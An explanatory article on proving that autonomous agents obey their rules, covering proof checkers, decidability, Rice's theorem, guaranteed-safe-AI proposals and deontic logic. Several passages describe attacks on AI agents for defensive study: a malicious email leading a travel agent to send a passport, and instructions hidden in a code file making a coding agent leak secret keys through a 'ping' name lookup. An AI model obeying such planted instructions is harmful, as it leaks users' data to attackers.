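# Proving that an autonomous agent obeys its rules: checking supplied proofs and finding proofs automatically

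## Agents, rules, proofs and checkers: the basic ideas

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. The actions may be payments, changes to files or the movements of a robot, and in many recent agents a language model chooses them. Whoever deploys an agent usually wants it to follow certain rules, such as staying within a budget or refunding only the customer who paid. One way to enforce these rules is to write them in a language with exact meaning and require a proof that each action complies before the agent takes it.

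Proving that an autonomous agent obeys its rules is a branch of formal verification, which uses logic and computation to establish claims in precise mathematical terms, whether about theorems or about hardware and software. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the textbook for the programming language and proof assistant Lean, distinguishes two ways a computer can help. A proof checker verifies a proof that someone has supplied, while a prover is given only the statement and must find the proof itself. According to the textbook, programs that search for proofs often give up some assurance of correctness for power and speed, and they can have bugs. Systems that focus on verification require a justification for every step, all the way down to the axioms, and typically need much more work from their users.

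Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello applied the idea to robots in 2005, proposing that mechanically checked proofs in a logic of obligation and permission could establish that a robot's action is permissible. A year later, in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) turned the proposal into a general policy that robots should perform only actions that a proof shows to be permissible under a code that humans have selected. They used hospital robots as the example. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, call the 2005 work an important first step, but note that it made proof checking possible without specifying a proof search that was guaranteed to end.

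### A payment under a spending limit

Suppose an agent may spend up to 100 units a month. It has spent 60 this month, and its next proposed payment is 30 plus a bank fee. Before the payment, the agent has no exact figure for the fee, only an upper limit of 5.

The owner's rule, in ordinary language, is "don't go over the limit". Turning it into a formal specification, which states the same rule in exact terms, requires deciding whether fees count towards the limit and whether a total of exactly 100 is acceptable. Here the answer to both is yes, so the specification is that after every payment, the total spent, including fees, is at most 100.

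That still leaves open what a payment does to the total. The world model supplies this. It is the formal description of what the agent's actions can do and how the surroundings can change, and in this case it is short. A payment p with a fee f raises the total from s to s + p + f. The fee lies somewhere between 0 and 5. No other payment goes out in the meantime. Specification and world model together yield the obligation, the exact statement that needs a proof before the payment may go ahead:

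For every fee f, if 0 ≤ f ≤ 5, then 60 + 30 + f ≤ 100.

An owner who preferred testing could run the payment in a simulator with fees of 1, 2 and 4, and see the limit hold each time. The fee of 5 would remain untried, and so would 3.50. Bringsjord and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring proof to testing: success on every trial so far is compatible with failure on the next. A proof deals with the whole range of fees at once. This one has four lines:

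1. f ≤ 5. (Assumption, from the world model.)
2. 60 + 30 + f ≤ 60 + 30 + 5. (Add 60 + 30 to both sides of line 1.)
3. 60 + 30 + 5 ≤ 100. (Arithmetic: the left side is 95.)
4. 60 + 30 + f ≤ 100. (Join lines 2 and 3: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c.)

The four lines assume nothing about the fee f except the bound in line 1, so the conclusion holds for any fee in the range. Bringsjord and colleagues describe this pattern as one of the standard rules of natural deduction, a style of formal proof that stays close to the way people argue. Under this rule, we prove "if P, then Q" by supposing P, deriving Q from it, and then dropping the supposition.

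*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same toy example to explain part of LeanGuard, a program that stands between a language model and its tools and allows a tool call only if rules written in Lean permit it. In that version, an account has spent 60 of 100 units and the agent proposes to spend 70, which the program can cut to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. LeanGuard is a gate, meaning a component that every action must pass through and that runs the action only if the required check succeeds.

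If the bank in fact charges 12, the payment takes the total to 102 and breaks the limit, even though the proof contains no mistake. The proof is about the world model, which was wrong about the bank. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence in their system. Their guarantee is relative to a formal specification that people have reviewed, and it assumes that the software that reads the account reports it accurately and that no consequential call bypasses the gate. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

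### Checking the proof and finding it

A checker works through the four lines in order. For line 1, it checks whether f ≤ 5 is among the assumptions. For line 2, it checks whether the same quantity was added to both sides. For line 3, it computes a sum and makes a comparison. For line 4, it compares the right side of line 2 with the left side of line 3 and finds them identical, so the joining rule applies. It also has to confirm that the final statement is the obligation the gate requires, since a valid proof of an easier statement would be useless. None of these checks requires an understanding of payments. The small trusted core of a checker, which makes the final decision on each step, is called its kernel.

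If line 1 had read f ≤ 3, the checker would reject the proof, because the world model contains no such assumption. The obligation would still be true, and the original four lines would still prove it. A rejection therefore shows a fault in the proof but does not settle whether the action is allowed. The checker applies the same test whether the proof was written by the agent, a person or an untrusted program. According to the Lean textbook, most proof assistants produce complete proof objects that other systems can check independently.

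A prover receives the obligation, the assumptions and the rules of inference, but none of the proof's lines. From f ≤ 5 it can correctly derive f + 1 ≤ 6, f + 2 ≤ 7, 2f ≤ 10 and so on without end, but none of these helps. The useful step is to add 60 + 30, which a person or a program designed for arithmetic can find at once from the goal. In less tidy problems, choosing the steps is the hard part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) works through a puzzle with three one-line assumptions and a one-line conclusion. A program that derives everything it can, level by level, needs 21 lines and derives one statement six times. A more disciplined strategy needs eight lines. According to the article, research problems can require derivations of hundreds of thousands of steps.

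### Sound, complete and decidable

A checker or prover is sound if it accepts only statements that follow from its assumptions. A search method is complete if, given unlimited time, it finds a proof whenever one exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats soundness as more important, because an incomplete program misses some truths, while an unsound one can draw false conclusions from true information. With an incomplete search method, the spending agent's gate sometimes holds back a payment it could have allowed, but an unsound checker or prover can certify a payment that takes the account over its limit.

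A class of statements is decidable if some program halts with the right yes or no for every statement in it. The spending example belongs to such a class because it involves only addition and comparison. The textbook chapter *Decision Procedures for Arithmetic* proves that a program can always determine whether a finite set of constraints of this sort has a solution. To apply this result, we can look for a fee that would break the limit. The fee would have to be at least 0, at most 5, and greater than 10, since 90 + f has to exceed 100. A number can be greater than 10 and at most 5 only if 10 is less than 5, which is false, so no such fee exists and the obligation is true. With more unknowns, the procedure removes them one at a time in the same way until only comparisons between plain numbers remain.

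A small addition to a language can make it undecidable. Statements about sums and comparisons of whole numbers are decidable, as Mojżesz Presburger first proved in 1926. But if the language also lets one unknown multiply another, as a rule about the number of items times the price of each might, no program can settle every whole-number statement in it, though many individual statements have easy proofs. Statements about real numbers remain decidable even with multiplication. A decidable problem can still take too long to solve. The elimination procedure above works well in practice, according to the chapter, but its worst-case running time is doubly exponential, which puts some large problems out of reach even though an answer is certain to exist.

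### What a search can return

A search for a proof can end with a proof, a counterexample, or neither in the time allowed. cvc5, an automatic solver for logical constraints, uses a different name for each outcome. The user submits the conditions for a violation, as in the search for a fee above 10, and asks whether anything satisfies them.

If nothing can satisfy the formula, the solver returns "unsat", which means that no fee breaks the limit and the obligation holds. cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* explains that the solver can also produce a proof of this result, which someone else can validate. Checking that proof at the gate removes the need to trust the solver.

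Now suppose the agent tries to pay 36 instead of 30. A fee above 4 would break the limit, and the world model allows a fee of 5, which would bring the total to 101. The solver returns "sat" with values that satisfy the conditions, such as f = 5. This is a counterexample, a situation that the world model allows and in which the rule is broken, and it proves the obligation false. The payment could still stay within the limit, since a fee of 2 would bring the total to only 98, but this is no longer guaranteed. Paying 35 would restore the guarantee, because the highest possible total would then be exactly 100.

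The remaining result is "unknown". cvc5's *UnknownExplanation* lists the possible reasons, including a time limit, a memory limit, a method that is incomplete for the problem and an unsupported feature. These reasons all concern the search rather than the payment, so **an "unknown" result shows neither that the action breaks the rule nor that it is safe.** With another second, the prover might have found a ten-line proof.

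The second and third results are easy to confuse, because a cautious gate blocks the action in both cases. In LeanGuard, for example, Sankar and colleagues built a search alongside the gate that tries a finite list of small changes to a refused call, looking for one that the rules provably permit. They replayed 252 refusals caused by the values in the call, and the search found a provably permitted change for 88. They warn that failing to find a repair for the other 164 among the candidates does not show that none exists.

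Designers must decide separately what an agent should do without a verdict. In the approach Bringsjord and colleagues described in 2006, if automated reasoning fails to settle whether an action is permissible, the robot suspends its behaviour and humans consider the question.

For some kinds of rule, the third result can in principle be ruled out. Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm covers a family of logics about what agents ought to see to, and always halts with a proof or a counterexample. They apply it to compliance checking, which tests whether a choice an agent is considering fits its obligations and the known facts. They acknowledge that such methods may not be best where decisions must be made fast. An agent with two seconds to decide can still run out of time before the algorithm finishes.

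## Deciding whether a machine-checked proof is needed

The owner of a spending agent can come to trust it by trying it out or by proving something about it. Bringsjord and colleagues call these the inductive and deductive approaches. They consider mechanized proof perhaps the most effective tool for establishing trust, but do not claim that every other approach must fail. Proofs take labour and computing time, so it makes sense to work out first how much the owner can learn from trials.

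### What a clean run of trials shows

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 test payments and stays within its limit every time. If each payment independently has probability p of exceeding the limit, the probability of no violations in 1,000 payments is (1 − p)^1000. This is about 5% at p = 0.3% and smaller for any larger p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.3%.

For n trials the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of keyhole operations. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* gives the same 0.3% for an adverse reaction that nobody has seen in 1,000 people.

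An agent that makes 10,000 payments a day could therefore average up to 30 violations a day without contradicting its test record. This figure is an upper bound and should not be used as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% upper bounds can give misleading results when used to make further predictions, and recommends starting from what is already known about the likely rate. The forecast depends on this starting point. Someone who initially considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would expect about 10 violations a day after the 1,000 clean trials, while another standard "neutral" starting point gives about 5.

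Lowering the ceiling to one violation a day takes 30,000 clean trials, and lowering it to one a year takes about 11 million. A simulator that handles ten payments a second would run the 30,000 in under an hour and the 11 million in about 13 days, so an owner who can tolerate an occasional overspend may not need a proof.

Testing takes far longer when failure could kill people. In the NASA study *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculate that the expected wait for a single failure is over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. Faster testing helps if the system handles few inputs in service. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait with one copy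 falls to 1.32 years. But someone also has to determine whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

All these figures assume that p is the same in use as in the tests. Butler and Finelli note that a probability that changes over time would require more testing. If the owner moves to a bank with different fees, or updates the language model that chooses the payments, p may change. The 1,000 old trials then don't bound the new rate unless there is a separate reason to think the two settings are alike.

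An adversary can change p on purpose. Suppose the agent overspends only when an invoice contains a particular sentence, which appears in one ordinary invoice in a million. A thousand trials will almost certainly miss it. The bound of 0.3% will be correct for ordinary invoices, but a fraudster who discovers the sentence can put it in every invoice.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, demonstrated the same gap with small programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them at random and ran each for a limited number of steps to see whether it performed a forbidden operation. A 128-step test caught every unsafe program among those whose true status the study could determine. For each of eight testing methods, Pérez-Acle then generated programs that run the method on themselves and do the opposite of what it predicts. Seven of the methods were wrong every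 time. The eighth was right because it ran each program for its full permitted time.

A proof that covers every invoice the world model allows also covers the rigged one, however rare the dangerous sentence is and whoever put it there.

### Why a machine has to check the proof

Mathematicians find errors in proofs largely by reading one another's work. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that proofs about programs could never benefit from this scrutiny, and that program verification was therefore bound to fail. On their account, mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem as its author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and others restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. Even then, errors can survive for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven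 years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs get no such attention because they are long and shallow, and "nobody is ever going to read" them. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and comes back to a 20,000-line proof. Programs also keep changing, and they saw no reason to expect a proof about one version to carry over to another, even if the two differed by a single line.

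These observations apply more strongly to agents. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each needs a proof, no team could read them all, and the agent may have written the proofs itself. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a travel agency's agent that arranges a family's trip. The agency may profit if the agent books a partner hotel, and a malicious email may persuade the agent to send the family's passport to a stranger. If this agent supplies the proof that its actions respect the contract, the family has no reason to trust any step without checking it. Having a person read the proof is a weak safeguard, because the proof is long, the reader gets tired, and the agent may be trying to mislead them.

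Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, replied that computers are very good at checking whether an argument follows formal rules, however dull it is. They borrowed an analogy from W. D. Maurer's 1979 response to the original paper: nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, because people trust the compiler. They also pointed out that social checking was failing even in mathematics. Reviewers spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof of the densest way to pack equal spheres and concluded that they believed it but could not check it thoroughly, so Hales started a project to have a machine check it.

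By 2009, people had used proof assistants to verify the four-colour theorem, optimising compilers and parts of modern operating systems. De Millo and colleagues had thought it impossible to verify any system large enough for real work, so they were wrong about this. There is also some evidence that the verified software is better. A reader commenting on Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, cited Csmith, a program that tests compilers with randomly generated code. Csmith found errors in every compiler its developers tried, but it found none in the verified part of one called CompCert after about six years of processor time.

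With a mechanical checker, people can scrutinize one small program that checks thousands of proofs, instead of reading each proof. In a post looking back at the 1979 paper he co-wrote, Lipton still holds that a good proof explains why something is true and leads to new results, which a correctness check does not. That fairly describes what mathematicians want, but a gate that releases payments only has to establish that the obligation is true.

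Lipton's other question, "Who proves that the specification is correct?", is harder to answer. The 1979 paper made the same objection. People's requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so somebody has to take an informal step between them. Asperti and colleagues accept this, and quote Maurer's view that a proof of correctness has a formal part and an informal part, neither of which is valid without the other. How much this matters depends on the rule. An owner can check the formal version of a spending limit by reading it for a few seconds. De Millo and colleagues gave an example at the other extreme, the payroll of the French National Railroad, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

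They also warned of what they called the Titanic effect. Designers who believe that a program cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, the failure is massive. The designers of the programming language Euclid, for example, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. An owner whose spending agent has been proved to obey its rules still has good reason to set a cap at the bank.

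### Rice's theorem: no test works for every program

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no program can take an arbitrary agent's code and determine whether the agent will always comply. By **Rice's theorem**, a property is undecidable if some programs have it, others lack it, and it depends only on what programs do. Undecidable means that no test can take every program and always halt with the right answer.

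The argument rests on Alan Turing's earlier result that no test can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a test existed, we could write a program G that takes any program's code and uses the test to find out whether that program stops when given its own code. G then does the opposite, running forever if the test returns "stops" and stopping if it returns "runs forever". The test would therefore be wrong about what G does when given its own code, whichever answer it returned.

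Next, suppose someone offers a test for whether an agent ever goes over its spending limit. Take any program M and any input w, and build this agent:

1. Run M on w without making any payments.
2. If M stops, pay out more than the limit.

This agent breaks the limit if M stops on w, and never breaks it otherwise. If the offered test worked for every agent, we could use it to find out whether M stops on w, for any M and w. Turing showed that this is impossible, so the offered test cannot work for every agent.

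The same trick works for any other property of behaviour. Let z be an agent that runs forever and never does anything visible, and let q be any agent such that exactly one of z and q has the property. Build an agent that silently runs M on w and behaves like q if M stops. This agent is indistinguishable from q if M stops and from z if it doesn't, so we could again use a test for the property to determine whether M stops.

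*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI models. It shows that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary model always satisfies a rule, even if people have already written the rule as a function that accepts or rejects each output. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a test can decide by counting.

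If an agent is ever going to break a prohibition, running it for long enough will show this, but no length of running without a violation confirms that it never will. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is only a few lines long, but it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote.

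A time limit makes the question decidable, since we can run the program for the permitted time and watch what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no test can be right about every program and always be much faster than running the program, because programs like the contrarian ones described earlier make any always-correct test use nearly all the time available. The finite memory of real computers does not help much either, because a program with m bits of memory can pass through 2^m different states, and even a few hundred bits give more states than any computer could visit.

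Rice's theorem rules out a test that handles all programs, but not proofs about particular ones. A designer therefore has to give up some generality.

One option is to restrict the programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's core, admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Simple restrictions can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible program in a toy setting and applied the crudest safe rule, which accepts only programs that contain no forbidden operation anywhere. It admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Melo and colleagues prefer to build systems from components and operations that already have proofs. They point out that an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, but an agent that calls one repeatedly in a loop may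 never finish. A counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps guarantees that it will finish.

Another option is to require the program's supplier to include a proof, as in proof-carrying code, so that the recipient only has to check it. This also excludes some safe programs. For example, a program could search for a proof of its own safety and break the rule if it finds one. A sound checker can never accept such a proof, because the program would then find it and break the rule. The program therefore searches forever and stays safe, but it has no proof of safety that the checker accepts.

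The remaining option is to judge each action separately. Arithmetic is enough to check whether 60 + 30 + f stays within 100 for every fee f up to 5, no matter what program or language model proposed the payment. A gate that runs such checks can stop every forbidden payment without predicting the agent's later behavior. It cannot make the agent pay its invoices, so a rule that requires the agent to eventually act needs more than a gate.

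### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the most ambitious case for proof in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that it is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. No system can do what is mathematically impossible, so a proved constraint would hold even if the system became far more intelligent than people. They expected AI to write the programs and find the proofs, while people relied on a simple checker they could understand.

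David Dalrymple and colleagues developed a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal combines a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces an auditable certificate that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach and try it on practical problems.

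Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof gives guarantees about symbols, while the threats that worry people most occur in the physical world. Predicting how a new molecule would affect human bodies, for instance, would require both an accurate model of very complicated biology and measurements nobody has. Dickson also doubted that AI would overcome these obstacles soon enough to matter.

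Much of the disagreement depends on what the rule is about. A payment system has a limited set of documented operations designed by people, so a model of it can be both short and accurate. Dickson's objections are all fairly weak in that case. They are much stronger against a promise that an AI system will never harm anyone, because the model would have to cover chemistry, medicine and how people react to what they read.

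Work published in 2026 clarifies this division. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* concludes from Rice's theorem that no verifier can certify that a general system behaves safely on all inputs. This is too strong if applied to every individual system, since the agent z above does nothing visible on any input and is easy to prove safe. Pérez-Acle draws the narrower conclusion that a gatekeeper cannot judge every program correctly but can admit programs from a checkable list. These theorems limit which systems proposals such as Dalrymple's can cover, but they do not refute those proposals, which never depended on a universal test.

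Ciliberto and colleagues promise much less than Tegmark and Omohundro did. They prove that an agent's actions comply with one contract, assuming the descriptions of the agent's tools are accurate. In the travel example, the hotel has to suit a family, and no formula captures that. The parties therefore agree in advance on a language model and a prompt for rating hotels out of ten, and the contract requires a rating of at least 7. The proof establishes that the hotel has the required rating, but whether the family will like it depends on the language model.

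They also argue that AI is removing the labor of writing specifications and proofs by hand, much as Tegmark and Omohundro hoped. Easier proofs make it practical to cover more rules of the kind people can already state and model, but they do not supply the biological measurements that Dickson found missing.

### When a proof is worth its cost

The gate can enforce many rules simply by evaluating them. This is enough when the gate has all the relevant facts at the moment of action and a short calculation settles the matter. If the fee is known to be 4, the gate only has to add 60, 30 and 4 and compare the total with 100, so a separate proof would add nothing. Even if the fee is uncertain, the gate can test just the highest possible fee, because the total rises with the fee. Ciliberto and colleagues likewise say that software that decides for itself whether to allow an action can enforce only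 rules simple enough to decide on the spot.

A proof becomes worthwhile when the rule covers more cases than the gate can evaluate and no single worst case can represent the rest. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a driverless car. It is easy to define a crash, but very hard to list in advance every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering would lead to one. With proofs, people can state the rule as the outcome they want to avoid and leave the agent to show that a particular manoeuvre is safe. The case for proof is stronger if an untrusted party supplies the program, if somebody gains by finding the one input that breaks it, or if the tolerable failure rate is too low to confirm by testing. It is weaker if the software changes every day and each change requires people to write a new proof by hand.

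Sometimes neither method applies, because nobody can state the rule exactly or nobody has a credible model of what the action will do. The rule "Don't upset the customer" has both problems. Trials are still useful because they measure how often customers complain, though they can't guarantee that the rate will be the same next month. The owner can also limit the agent's authority or require a person to approve its messages. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot help where humans are unable to formulate a code for the robot to follow. They strongly recommend against deploying robots in life-or-death situations if the relevant experts cannot express the governing principles in clear English.

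## Writing the rules so that something can be proved

Even if an owner can state a rule in clear English, they still have to restate it in terms of what a gate can observe. For example, a shop's agent might issue refunds under the instruction "never refund a customer more than they paid".

The owner first lists the actions the agent can take. One is a refund, which sends an amount of money to an account for a particular order. Next the owner chooses the state, meaning the facts the rule depends on. Here that seems to be how much the customer paid for each order. The rule is then a condition on the action and the state, in this case that the refund must be no larger than what the customer paid for that order.

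After that, the owner tries to break the formal rule by looking for cases that satisfy it and violate the intention. A customer who paid 80 could receive two refunds of 50, since each is smaller than 80. To prevent this, the state also has to include the total already refunded on the order, and the rule becomes:

refunded so far + amount ≤ paid

The agent could still send the 80 to a stranger, so the owner requires the money to go to the account that paid. If the agent can also issue vouchers, it could follow a full refund with a voucher for 80. The rule wouldn't cover the voucher because the list of actions didn't include vouchers. Other mistakes make a rule too strict. A customer who has closed the account that paid can no longer get a refund, which the owner never intended.

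Incomplete lists of actions are a common problem. A rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the formal term for sending covers every way of sending, as Schneider pointed out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes such a gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it ran "ping", which tests a network connection, without asking. Ping looks up a machine's address by name before contacting it. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them into that name, and the lookup would then carry the keys to the attacker.

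Schneider recommends deriving consequences from the formal rule, evaluating it on particular scenarios, or building a prototype and watching what it does. *ActGov* (2026) automates part of this work. A language model drafts the rules, using records of harmless tasks to find rules that are too strict and records of attacks to find missing conditions. The system describes every situation with a fixed, finite set of values, so a solver can check every situation for gaps and conflicts between rules and return any it finds as counterexamples. An administrator reviews the result. The solver covers only situations those values can describe, so it will not find the voucher problem if nobody included vouchers.

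### Duties and permissions: two robots in a hospital

The refund rule compares amounts, which ordinary logic and arithmetic can express. Rules about who must do what often need more. Deontic logic is the branch of symbolic logic that studies how ideas such as "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" affect what follows from what (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontic Logic*, 2006). Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds one operator to ordinary logic, written here as Ought(P) and read "it ought to be that P". This operator does not specify who has to act, so "it ought to be that the patient gets the medication" leaves open which robot should bring it.

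Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic that John Horty developed and Yuko Murakami later axiomatized and showed to be decidable. It has two operators that name an agent:

- Ought(R, P): robot R ought to see to it that P.
- Does(R, P): robot R sees to it that P.

In one example, two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very costly drug. R1 could end its patient's life support without authorization to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. The best outcome is that neither robot does this, and the worst is that both do. If only one does, the outcome is worse when R1 ends life support than when R2 delays the drug.

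The researchers considered four candidate ethical codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code that requires R1 to end life support, and J* adds a duty for R2 to delay the drug. O is closer to common sense and requires R2 not to delay the drug, and O* adds a duty for R1 not to end life support. For each code, the researchers used an automated system to check whether the best outcome is provable from it.

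| Code | R1's duty | R2's duty | Outcomes still possible | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None | Worst or second worst | No |
| O | None | Give the drug on time | Best or second worst | No |
| J* | End life support | Delay the drug | Worst | No |
| O* | Keep life support on | Give the drug on time | Best | Yes |

The proof for O* is short:

1. O* is in force. (Supposition.)
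2. Ought(R2, not delay). (O* includes O.)
3. Ought(R1, not end life support). (From O*.)
4. Does(R2, not delay) and Does(R1, not end life support). (From lines 2 and 3, assuming that the robots meet these obligations.)
5. The best outcome follows. (From the description of the outcomes.)

A sensible rule can easily leave a gap, as Code O does. It doesn't require harm, but it gives R1 no duty concerning life support. The code is therefore satisfied even if R2 delivers the drug and R1 ends life support, and this counterexample is why the answer is no.

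In line 4, the researchers assume that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations, meaning that a robot sees to P whenever it ought to see to it that it ought to see to P. They treat the duties in the example as stringent. The proof therefore shows that O* is the right code to install if the robots are obedient. Showing that either robot's software is obedient would require a separate proof.

A real hospital would need many more formulas than this. Besides the code, Bringsjord and colleagues included general truths, such as those about the order of events in time, and local facts, such as the building's floor plan. They expected the total to stay below about four million formulas, which they thought the provers of 2006 could handle fast enough.

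### What to do after a rule has been broken

Even a carefully gated agent can end up in a state that its rules forbid. An unexpectedly high bank fee can take the spending agent over its limit, and the agent's owner will want rules for what happens next. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that such rules are surprisingly hard to write in deontic logic. Bringsjord and colleagues present his puzzle with a surgeon named Jones. Let s stand for "Jones performs the lifesaving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient he is going to perform it". Four statements describe the situation:

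1. Ought(s). Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. Ought(if s, then t). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient so.
3. If not s, then Ought(not t). If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. Not s. He doesn't perform it.

All four could easily be true of a real hospital. But standard deontic logic has an axiom that if Q ought to follow from P, and P ought to be, then Q ought to be. It has another that a statement and its opposite can't both be obligatory. The derivation continues:

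5. Ought(t). (From 1 and 2, by the first axiom.)
6. Ought(not t). (From 3 and 4.)
7. Not Ought(not t). (From 5, by the second axiom.)

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Once Jones has failed to operate, a prover could correctly derive that any action is permissible, and a gate with a sound checker would accept the proof.

Dropping the second axiom removes the formal contradiction, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* notes that telling the patient would still be both obligatory and forbidden, and that in systems of this type one such conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Moving the "ought" in statement 3 to the front, to give Ought(if not s, then not t), restores consistency, but the new statement already follows from statement 1, so it adds nothing. By the same reasoning,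 statement 1 implies that it ought to be that if Jones doesn't operate, he burns down the hospital.

More promising systems treat "B ought to be, given A" as a basic notion, rather than building it out of "if" and "ought". In José Carmo and Andrew Jones's version, someone who has decided to break a promise can have both an ideal obligation to keep it and not apologise and an actual obligation to apologise, without contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which obligation should guide action, since nobody can satisfy both.

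For a spending agent, a simpler solution is to write the rules in terms of the state, without "ought". While the total is at most 100, the agent may make payments that keep it at or below 100 and may not send an overspending alert. When the total is above 100, the agent may only send the alert. Each state has one set of permitted actions, so the two instructions never apply together. However, these rules no longer express that the overspend was wrong, so the owner needs a separate record of violations. Whichever notation the owner chooses, it is worth checking that the rules are consistent in states where one of them has already been broken. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method made no provision for such states.

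### Which rules a gate can enforce

A gate works by stopping actions, and some rules cannot be enforced this way however clearly people write them. Schneider analysed mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it just before it breaks a rule. Such a mechanism can use only what the program has done so far, not what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule has three features: each run of the program can be judged on its own, nothing later in a run can repair a violation, and every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. Rules with these features are called safety properties, usually summarised as "nothing bad ever happens".

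The spending limit is a safety property because it must hold at every moment. A ban on sending messages after reading a file is also a safety property. To enforce this ban, the gate only has to record whether the agent has read a file, and block all messages once it has. Safety properties are also easy to combine. If several gates each enforce one rule, the agent can only do what all of them allow.

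A gate can't enforce a duty to pay every invoice eventually, because that duty is not a safety property. However long an invoice has been waiting, the agent could still pay it tomorrow, so the gate can never observe a violation. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A gate can prevent the seller from doing anything other than providing the service, but the seller can still stop without providing it.

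Adding a deadline makes the violation observable, but it doesn't make the duty enforceable, because a gate can't stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made this precise by separating actions that a gate can prevent from events that it can only observe. They compare two rules about time:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for 3 time units.
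- After a request, delivery must follow within 3 time units, unless the system stops first.

The waiting period and the delivery deadline are both safety properties. A gate can enforce the waiting period by refusing logins until enough time has passed. It can't enforce the delivery deadline, because the passing of time breaks that rule and the gate can't stop the clock. The gate could refuse all requests, but this would also block those the system would have delivered on time. Schneider notes that a limit counted in the program's own steps is enforceable, since halting the program halts the count. For a limit in seconds, the owner needs a proof that the program will act in time, including assumptions about the speed of the computer and the network.

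Limits on information flow fail for another reason. Suppose the agent has read a salary file and then sends the message "See you at three". Whether the message leaks anything depends on what the agent would have sent if the salaries had been different, so inspecting this one run can't show whether there was a leak. If the agent would have written "three" for a high salary and "four" for a low one, the message reveals that the salary is high.

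A gate can prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as sending nothing after reading the salary file, but this also blocks harmless messages. A more precise method labels data and carries the labels through the program, so that anything computed from the salaries is also marked confidential. Language models make this difficult because they process all their input together. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output carries every label on its input. After a few steps, nearly all the data has nearly every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece of data from another.

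### Words without a formal definition

Another difficulty with "Don't share sensitive data" is that no formal language comes with a definition of "sensitive". A formula can easily hide this problem. Bringsjord and colleagues, for example, formalize the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids robots to harm people. In words, if a state of affairs is injurious to any human, every robot ought to prevent it. A machine can process this formula, but the formula leaves "injurious" undefined, and everything that people might disagree about depends on what that word means.

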